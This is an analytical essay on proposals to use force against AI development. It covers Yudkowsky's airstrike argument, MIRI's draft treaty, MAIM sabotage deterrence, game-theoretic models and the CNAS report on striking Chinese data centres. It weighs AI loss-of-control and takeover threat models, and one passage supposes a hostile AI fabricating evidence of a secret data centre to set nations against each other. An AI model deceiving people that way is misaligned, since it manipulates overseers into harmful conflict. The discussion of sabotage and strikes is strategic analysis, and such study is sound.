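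The numbers in this example are invented. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. The strike has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion people, so the expected loss from war is 200 million lives in every case.

| Invented case | Intelligence is right | System would kill everyone | Strike prevents it | Fall in probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
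| A. Near-certainty of doom | 90% | 95% | 50% | 42.75% | 3.42 billion | Yes |
| B. One chance in ten | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% | 360 million | Yes |
| C. As B, with doubtful intelligence | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 200 million | Breaks even |
| D. As B, with a less effective strike | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 72 million | No |
| E. As B, with a less dangerous system | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.45% | 36 million | No |
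| F. As A, with a nearly useless strike | 90% | 95% | 2% | 1.71% | 137 million | No |

Case A is close to Yudkowsky's position. The strike would pass even if war were certain, because 3.42 billion is more than 1 billion. Given his beliefs, the arithmetic supports ranking extinction as worse than nuclear war, provided that the strike has a reasonable chance of working. In Case F it does not, so even someone almost sure of doom should refuse to risk war for a strike that would hardly change the outcome.

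Case B resembles the argument in the draft treaty, where Scher and colleagues repeatedly say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments spend heavily to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people, as in the nuclear industry, but those precautions do not carry a risk of war. In case B, raising the chance of war from 20% to 40% would reverse the answer.

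The 10% figure also refers to AI development as a whole, while a strike hits one site, which carries only part of the total risk. A person can consistently believe that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction this century and that any particular system now in training has less than a 1% chance. This is case E, which fails by a wide margin. The 10% argument therefore supports a general ban much better than it supports any given attack.

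Bad intelligence does more harm than the table shows. In case C it only reduces the benefit, but in reality the coalition would also have bombed a country without cause, and its next accusation would be harder to believe, as happened after American and British claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 turned out to be false. Critics of Yudkowsky's article have raised the stranger possibility that a hostile AI could fabricate evidence of a secret data centre to make its opponents fight each other, which would be easier under a rule of responding to such evidence with airstrikes.

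A strike could also make catastrophe more likely. The country attacked, and others watching, might hide their data centres, cut back on safety work to save time, or abandon the treaty. If these effects outweighed the delay, the left side of the inequality would be negative, and a higher death toll from extinction would strengthen the case against striking. This matters for people who count future generations among the victims. If extinction means the loss of 800 billion lives instead of 8 billion, every case in the table satisfies the inequality. The same multiplication applies to any harm that a nuclear war does to humanity's long-term prospects, including its chances of cooperating on AI afterwards.

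Passing the test is not enough to justify a strike, since sanctions or a chip embargo might bring the same benefit at less risk. A policy of threatening strikes must also be judged differently from a single strike, because if the threat works, nobody builds the forbidden data centre and there is no war. Scher and colleagues defend their explicit article on force partly on the grounds that clear consequences deter better than vague ones. But leaders who want the threat to be believed must be ready to carry it out in doubtful cases too, some of which will look like C or D.

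### How arms control deals with violators

Yudkowsky's defenders say he asked for nothing unusual, since governments have long treated bombing foreign nuclear facilities as an option. They argue that if superintelligence is more dangerous than a nuclear weapon, governments should be at least as strict about it. Scher and colleagues list several cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had earlier destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither strike was followed by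 a war.

None of these countries had nuclear weapons, so the cases are weak evidence of what would follow an attack on a state that has them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not authorise any of the attacks, and its members do not agree under it to accept airstrikes from each other. The attacking states instead claimed self-defence or relied on disputed readings of Security Council resolutions.

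When a state did obtain the bomb, other states generally let it keep it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and in 2006 tested a weapon, and UN sanctions did not stop its programme. Most arms-control agreements rely on inspections, sanctions and the knowledge that if one side cheats, the other will too. The draft models much of its dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets its members recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN.

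The critics are right that a standing permission to bomb violators and outsiders would have almost no precedent. Scher and colleagues partly concede this, noting that precedents show a measure is feasible but not that it will work. They answer that the world survived the failures of nuclear arms control but would not survive one superintelligence. If they are right, the weak enforcement of older treaties is a poor model. But this answer depends on the first step of the argument, and a government that puts the danger at 1% has no reason to abandon the older practice.

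### Nuclear powers and states that never agreed

The most serious practical objection is that threats of this kind do not work on nuclear powers. Suppose China announced that AI was about to kill everyone and threatened to bomb data centres in California unless the United States closed its leading laboratories within six months. Almost nobody expects that the US government would comply. It would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. It might well speed up its AI work and protect its data centres better. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war with another nuclear power, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

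Supporters reply that the proposal assumes the United States and China have both accepted the danger and signed. The likely offender would then be a smaller country facing almost everyone else, and it would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions long before anyone sent aircraft. This is a good answer for most countries, but it also weakens the case for airstrikes, since a world that united could cut an offender off from chips, money and the internet. The reply does not cover the case where the United States, China or another nuclear power turns against the ban. Barnett and Scher expect a low risk of war under a halt, which is plausible while the great powers want the halt to continue. If one of them stopped wanting it, the situation would be much like the one with the ultimatum.

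Another objection is that the ban would be enforced against countries that never agreed to it. A poor state outside the treaty might train a large model to find a cure for a disease common among its people. Under the draft, it could not buy AI chips from any member, and other countries might bomb the ones it had. Only members promise not to retaliate, so this state would have every right to regard the attack as an act of war. The draft says that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require pre-emptive action. But the article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and only a very broad reading would count a training run as an armed attack.

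Supporters can answer that the neighbours of such a state have not consented to the risk of extinction either. The draft also lets members keep and use AI chips under supervision in exchange for joining. But it gives the two strongest AI powers a permanent veto over what counts as too dangerous, and everyone else a right to be consulted. A small country that fears extinction might still reasonably doubt that Washington and Beijing would apply the rules to it as leniently as to themselves.

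Yudkowsky defends his own position more generally in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that calling for a law means calling for force, and that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. He considers lawful force acceptable because it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Everyone knows the rule in advance and can stay safe by obeying it. A treaty that confines large AI chips to supervised data centres would work the same way, and if it worked well there would be no airstrikes.

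Punishment is predictable under a domestic law that courts apply and police enforce. A tax evader can predict what will happen to him because the officials who punish him are themselves subject to rules. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than private punishment but questioned whether being a state is what makes force predictable. The reader argued that Parliament's legitimacy in its war against Charles I came from norms that the Crown was violating, not from Parliament's earlier standing as part of the state. The point also applies to states that bomb other states. Citing a treaty does not make a government predictable if it decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, the emergency is real and its response was proportionate. The deadlines, public statements and Council review in the MIRI draft are meant to solve this problem.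 The review is weakest for the two countries most able to carry out a strike, whose predictability matters most, because each can veto a judgement against itself.

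## Threatened sabotage as a deterrent between states

The procedures in MIRI's draft treaty depend on the United States and China agreeing about violations. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is meant to work without such agreement. MAIM relies on the fear of sabotage to keep rival states from racing to superintelligence.

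Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that pulls far ahead in AI could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and may then be able to disarm its rivals. Those rivals cannot rely on its promise not to. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

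They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. Critics had pointed out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, too close for either country to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

### A forecast and a recommendation

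Delaney separates two claims that readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* often confuse. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that states will restrain each other through sabotage and threats of sabotage. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that governments maintain this situation and make it more stable, because it is the safest likely route to superintelligence. A person can believe the forecast and reject the recommendation, for example by expecting sabotage and trying to prevent it.

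Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but also wrote that states were "already approaching" it. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version for general readers published in TIME, MAIM's proponents wrote only that they expected it to "become the default regime".

There is little evidence that states already deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), one of the first detailed critiques, MIRI's governance team asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was thinking along these lines. In Mazarr's account, American officials assumed that they were ahead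 and would stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expected a gradual competition. Covert sabotage might go unnoticed, but a threat cannot deter a government that is unaware of it.

Delaney estimated the probability of the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave about 70% to the first premise, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thought it about 60% likely that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happened, he thought it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

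The figures are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them noticeably alter the total. For example, 80%, 70% and 70% would give 39%. His doubts are more informative than the total. Many influential people in China are sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time. Missile attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are also far outside what governments now consider acceptable. And American leaders might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, even if a settlement served them better.

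### The ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and kinetic attacks on data centres. Beyond these, they mention wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They treat kinetic attacks as a last resort.

A state that starts with the milder measures on an escalation ladder shows its rival what it objects to and gives it a chance to stop before anyone fires a missile. MIRI adds that a ladder is also useful because the attacker may not know whether the milder measures work until it has tried them.

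Proponents of MAIM want governments to explain the escalation ladder in advance, discuss with each other which projects would provoke a response, and tie sabotage to specific national security interests. They also want data centres built far from cities and military installations, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider conflict. They say governments should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. Over time, inspections and checks on the location of chips would supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

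A government that followed the advice against heavy protection would leave its most valuable projects exposed. By the same reasoning, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals could then see less and might turn to missiles sooner. A company could still try to keep out criminals while remaining open to a great power's intelligence service. But a foreign service that can look at a model may be able to copy it, and the more groups that have the model, the harder it is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

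### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Both arrangements deliberately leave states vulnerable. In 1972, the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that neither would believe it could attack and survive the retaliation. The advice not to harden data centres has a similar purpose. MAIM and MAD differ a good deal in other respects.

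| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable an AI project, with wider attacks possible if that fails |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival gains a dominant AI |
| How it recognises the trigger | Warning systems and nuclear explosions | Espionage and, if rivals agree, inspections |
| What the threat is for | To punish an act | To prevent a capability |
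| What must remain intact | Enough weapons to strike back | The ability to reach the rival's project |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences. They call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, not to nuclear retaliation. They say they drew the parallel with MAD to explain the idea and that their argument rests on the features of AI. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, but they need MAIM to last only some years, until states could move to something easier to verify.

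Mazarr thinks the difference in timing undermines the whole analogy. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would keep enough weapons to retaliate. MAIM, by contrast, depends on striking first. A leader who was unsure during a nuclear crisis could usually wait and still respond, but a leader who waits under MAIM may lose the chance.

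An attack on a research project that might give a rival dominance later is preventive in the usual sense, rather than preemptive, because preemption responds to an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. But the longer the process takes, the harder it is to describe the danger as imminent.

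### When the threat would work

For MAIM to hold, one state must prefer not to race, and another must be willing to carry out its threat. A state that is thinking of racing will hold back only if

The threat of sabotage deters a state from pursuing an AI project when the expected loss from being stopped is greater than the expected gain from success plus the expected loss from holding back. The expected loss from being stopped is the chance that the rival stops the project multiplied by the extra loss in that case. The expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the gain from success.

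The extra loss is what a state would lose through sabotage but not by giving up voluntarily, such as wrecked buildings or a wider war. The last term represents the fear that someone else will win the race.

The state that makes the threat compares expected losses, much as the enforcer of a ban would. It has reason to attack only if

(chance that the attack stops the project) × (loss if the project succeeds) > (chance of war) × (loss from war).

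The numbers in the table are invented. If the racing state achieves dominance, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. The rival would lose 150 in a war, and a project that nobody attacks always succeeds.

| Invented case | Attack stops project | Extra loss to racer | Chance of war | Racing state | Threatening state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | 10% | 10 | 2% | 1 < 90: races | 10 > 3: attacks |
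| B. Missile strike | 70% | 50 | 30% | 35 > 30: holds back | 70 > 45: would attack |
| C. As B, with a higher risk of war | 70% | 50 | 50% | 35 > 30, but only if it believes the threat | 70 < 75: does not attack |
| D. As B, with an even chance of hitting the wrong site | 35% | 50 | 30% | 17.5 < 65: races | 35 < 45: does not attack |
| E. As B, with an expected loss of 20 from holding back | 70% | 50 | 30% | 35 < 50: races | 70 > 45: attacks |

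Proponents of MAIM hope for case B, in which the threat is strong enough to deter and credible enough that nobody has to carry it out. In case C the threat is a bluff, and the racing state may work that out. Case E ends in an attack even though both governments have calculated correctly, because the racing state fears coming second more than it fears sabotage.

In case A, both the sabotage and the race continue. MIRI describes a similar pattern in two tabletop exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and AI development slowed but didn't stop. The writer had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the results of such games depend on what their designers assume about the effects of an attack.

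The example shows why the ladder is hard to rely on. A state can carry out the milder threats at little risk, but they deter little, and the threats that might deter are dangerous to carry out. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND within days of MAIM's publication. A state that halts its own project loses roughly as much as it would in a successful attack, so it has reason to keep racing unless it is certain to fail.

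A government could raise the extra loss by threatening other things the rival values. If the loss were 400 instead of 50, a 20% chance of being stopped would be enough to balance the gain in case B. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens the rival with harm even if the act succeeds. Strategists generally regard punishment as more escalatory. Here it would mean threatening something like a general war over a research programme.

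Whether a state would attack also depends on how bad it would be to live with a dominant rival. If the loss were 150 instead of 100, the threatening state in case C would attack after all, since 105 is more than 75. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that people overestimate this loss. He argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons nor a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its command systems off any network. If he is right, a nuclear power would have much less reason to risk war over a rival's AI. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so they may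 still attack if they wrongly expect a rival to disarm them.

### What the RAND game finds

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND in June 2026, models the race between the United States and China mathematically. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s (*The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND, 2025). In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation by both countries brings the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

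He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others.

The result about repetition is surprising because in many repeated games players cooperate for fear of punishment in later rounds. A plausible explanation is that this fear weakens if one breakthrough could decide the contest, since the winner need not worry about later rounds.

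Root's game gives some support to MAIM as a forecast, because sabotage emerges without anyone recommending it, but less support to MAIM as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of sabotage to produce restraint, while the countries in the basic game carry out sabotage and lose the growth that cooperation would have brought. The game also has only two players, whereas Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

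Results of this kind depend on the payoffs that the modeller chooses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with a simpler game about racing. They first give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. After allowing for the dangers of a race and the possibility that the winner will not dominate anyone, they reduce the 4 to 3 and the 2s to 1. A country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. They warn that the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size. But the change shows that leaders who doubt that AGI brings dominance face a different game from leaders who expect it.

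### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

A government may not know how far a rival's AI has advanced, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, makes this the main objection to MAIM. Arnold also worries that a sudden advance could catch states off guard. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that later training or new software around a finished model can extend its abilities. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

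Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rival technology, that security at most AI laboratories is lax, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right that abandoning the doctrine would not make rivals easier to observe. But a mistaken report does more damage if both governments have promised to act on intelligence. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

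Inspections could reduce the problem, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would help states demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use the threat to get inspections. It could instead threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, but that looks much more like blackmail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum notice a similar difficulty. A government is deterred only if it thinks its rivals regard advanced AI as a mortal danger, so leaders must already believe in MAIM for it to restrain them.

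Critics also ask what exactly would justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, lists a clear red line among the things that made nuclear deterrence work. AI research can become more automated gradually, without a rival obviously crossing the line on any particular day. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields, which would leave no single moment for an attack.

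Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as their red line, but they argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws with imprecise standards, such as the requirement to act "reasonably". Delaney adds that Russia cannot know exactly which flight over NATO territory would lead a member to shoot down its aircraft, yet the possibility still restrains it.

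This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but it does not fully meet the objection about gradual progress. Both sides can see a national power failure or an aircraft over a border. They may disagree about whether it was serious enough to justify force, but usually not about whether it happened. With a recursion, they may disagree about both. MIRI therefore recommends earlier lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. These would be easier to observe, but enforcing them would also hold back much useful AI, as a treaty limit on computation would.

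### Retaliation, haste and secrecy

Proponents have a harder time explaining why a nuclear power would let another bomb its data centres without retaliating. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could reach the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks China might reasonably fear fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil, and that the United States might dismiss a Chinese warning because China did not act on earlier "final warnings".

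Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest AI projects are concentrated, expensive and hard to move underground, and that powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and works even if the victim cannot tell who carried out the sabotage. That is true of the mechanism they describe, in which a state acts against a project and not in revenge. But the critics also worry about how the victim will respond. Secrecy may protect a covert saboteur from reprisals, but it would be obvious who had launched a large missile attack. Anonymity therefore helps most with the kinds of sabotage that are already least likely to lead to escalation.

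The fear of sabotage could also lead a state to hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might use it to prevent their attack. The state might also hide its work, spread it over many places or protect it better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI may make the leading projects very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, and they might hit a data centre unrelated to the project they feared.

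Hendrycks and Khoja do not accept that such a reaction would make MAIM useless. Protecting a project takes money and time, which slows the race. A government that builds fortifications and refuses inspections also reveals its intentions, after which others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not specify those steps, but espionage and milder sabotage would have failed by then, so they presumably mean the higher rungs of the escalation ladder. They also say that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a leading project or stealing its models.

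Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that even successful deterrence would probably not last, because better chips and methods will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without very large data centres. They think deterrence could gain time for safety research, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance were close. They do not know whether it would lower the overall risk of nuclear war, because an unrestrained race carries that risk too. Sarah Kreps, in the collection with Fearon and Mueller, however, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period during which states are unsure of each other's abilities, which a policy that delayed AGI without improving inspection could prolong.

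Several critics have since proposed protecting data centres rather than leaving them exposed. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and defends its own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. Neither proposal depends on a threat that leaders may not want to carry out. But a rival that believes in MAIM could see these defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, and Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

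### Does a stable order make strikes easier to propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents attacks on AI projects as something great powers will do in any case, and recommends that governments manage them well. Most advocates of exceptional measures, by contrast, admit that the measures are exceptional. The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) also makes the attacks seem less exceptional, since "malfunction" describes what happens to the machine and leaves out the people who attack it.

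Hendrycks and Khoja expect that "norms will adapt to strategic realities" and that states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad once officials understand superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, that other states may consider it an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. If governments accepted this argument, a future advocate of bombing would no longer have to justify attacking a research project in peacetime.

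Nobody has shown that MAIM caused later proposals to strike data centres, and its publication also prompted opposition. Critics at RAND responded almost at once and later developed alternatives, and Mazarr credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate. If MAIM's forecast is right, avoiding the subject would also be dangerous, because governments could stumble into sabotage without having discussed its limits. The doctrine probably makes strikes easier to propose, but it may also make them easier to criticise.

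The greater risk is that a government will adopt MAIM's threat of sabotage without accepting the restraint that goes with it. Under MAIM, American projects are as open to sabotage as Chinese ones, and each country gives up its own bid for dominance. The article in TIME acknowledges that rivals would not tolerate an American monopoly either. But it also recommends MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and "restrict the ambitions of rivals", and an American official would probably understand it that way. If the United States threatened Chinese data centres while racing ahead with its own, it would be following a different policy, and China would have no reason to see the arrangement as mutual.

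## Striking first to stop a rival state

A government that planned to bomb Chinese data centres while expanding its own would need the argument for preventive war, that a state should fight a rising rival while it still can. Applied to AI, the argument is that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and that others could stop it only in a short period beforehand. Because that period would be too short to prepare in, a state would have to be ready before it began. The government could not appeal to MAIM, the much newer doctrine of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed.

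### Why a state might prefer war now

Political scientists explain preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would often rather promise its rival concessions than fight, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong.

Suppose that two states dispute things worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war today is worth 40 to either. One of them is about to reach AGI, which will cut the other's chance of winning to 10%. War will then be worth nothing to the other state, which will have to accept almost any terms. The rising state can promise its rival 45 for ever, which both would prefer to a war today. But the rival has no reason to believe the promise, so it attacks before the rising state reaches AGI.

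The result depends on these invented numbers. If AGI lowers the weaker state's chance only to 45%, that state loses 5 by waiting, and the rising state can make up the difference with a concession today. If war does 60 in damage to each side, as a nuclear war easily might, fighting today is worth −10 and the weaker state does better to give in. The argument therefore holds only if the shift in power is large and the damage to the attacker is small enough for war to be worthwhile.

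Leopold Aschenbrenner described the shift in power in his 2024 essay. In the chapter *the free world must prevail*, he imagined millions or billions of mouse-sized drones finding and sabotaging an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A war against a country with such weapons would "simply be no contest". Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies had to race to get there first. A reader who accepts his premise but expects to lose the race can use it to argue for bombing the country likely to win.

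*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents the same fear as a timeline of events. In the scenario, China steals an advanced American model, AI systems speed up AI research, and American officials make contingency plans that include attacks on Chinese data centres. In one of the two endings, AI that neither government controls kills humanity. The argument for preventive war leaves out that danger because it assumes that whoever builds AGI first will control it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners, and that this could end in catastrophic accidents as well as violent conflict.

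Think tanks were discussing military action before Stokes wrote his report. A commentary from CNAS (2025) that December described proposals ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military pre-emption. It recommended humility, since nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

### What Stokes proposes

*Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes's report for CNAS, considers a hypothetical world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes does not predict that AGI will arrive, and he describes his method as "informed speculation".

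Stokes doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which means finding valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, he writes, this "could prove unworkable". He also doubts that China is racing towards AGI as single-mindedly as many Americans suppose. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community is not guided by that goal the way Silicon Valley is, and Stokes thinks it might never be.

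Stokes then considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The options that drew attention are for a United States that has fallen behind. Since the United States currently leads, he has to assume an unexpected Chinese advance. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reports that he cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads by some months, but thinks a breakthrough could come in a field such as robotics.

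Stokes's options for stopping China are diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and, last, bombing. Stokes writes, in passages Wilkins quotes, that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Strikes could come either after China had AGI or before, to prevent it. Stokes warns that bombing would "cross a major threshold", a phrase TechRadar uses as a heading, and that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

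He also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. He considers this defensible because, he says, China has long stolen American technology. But he admits that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised for that kind of espionage.

The scenario exercise, which would explore when and how the United States might intervene, is one of nine recommendations in the report's summary. Others are to track the inputs to AGI, keep American technology from helping Chinese developers, and open diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as with allies. *Sharper* (2026), a digest of CNAS's work on Chinese AI, lists an article in which Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urge President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping and agree on measures to prevent accidents.

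At the online event on 3 September, Stokes called for a review of the intelligence that a strike would require. He compared the task to that of earlier officials, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and reasoned about what the science meant for policy. He expected little from the coming talks between Trump and Xi, and said the best case was for both sides to find them constructive.

The list of options mostly describes strikes rather than demanding them, although Stokes goes a little further, saying that the government should consider strikes in some circumstances. The exercise and the intelligence review are forms of planning.

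However, planning for a strike can influence the decision whether to launch one. Players in an exercise about "when and how" to intervene could easily skip the question of whether to intervene at all, although they might also find that no version of the plan works. And if an agency lists the evidence it would need for a strike, a future president could claim to have that evidence.

### The reaction in China

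Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was more worried about the think tank's connections than its ideas. Its editorial pointed out that Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, had co-founded CNAS, and that Stokes had worked in the White House himself. It warned that such ideas could later pass "through the revolving door into official policy". The concern is reasonable, because think-tank staff in Washington often move into government, but it is not evidence that any official has adopted the idea. The editorial also took Stokes's remark about working backwards from science to policy as an admission that he wanted to influence policy from the start. He was describing a way of reasoning, though think tanks do generally hope to influence policy.

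A more substantial point in the editorial is that if precedent allows a government to attack another country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids by calling them a strategic threat, no country's digital infrastructure is safe, including America's.

Guancha was more careful to distinguish the think-tank report from a decision of the American government, but said that open discussion of such strikes in itself poisons the atmosphere.

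The harshest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times* who holds no government office. On the evening of 4 September, he wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war, according to *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). He said it should retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against the American mainland, for which he suggested an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads before 2030, the date by which the Pentagon expects it to pass that number. Hu said that he did not want a war and that firm preparations were the best way to avoid one.

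The Chinese government does not seem to have commented on the report. Its foreign ministry did respond that week to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. The Associated Press (2026) reported that a spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for more cooperation between the two countries. The two governments were already planning their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (I-Media).

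### Could China claim the same right?

TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself, if AGI in the wrong hands is as dangerous as advocates of striking first claim. The question is difficult for Americans who defend such strikes because the United States is ahead. If being months behind in a decisive race justified an attack, China would currently have a stronger case for bombing American data centres than the United States would have for bombing Chinese ones.

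One reply is that the two governments differ. Aschenbrenner thinks the free world would use superintelligence better than a dictatorship would, and many people outside China would agree. This may be a good reason to prefer an American lead, but it gives Chinese leaders no reason to accept one, and they would decide whether to strike. Stokes partly avoids the problem because he advises American officials and does not claim that every state has a right to strike. But Chinese leaders can also learn from plans for preventive strikes how the United States would reason in their position.

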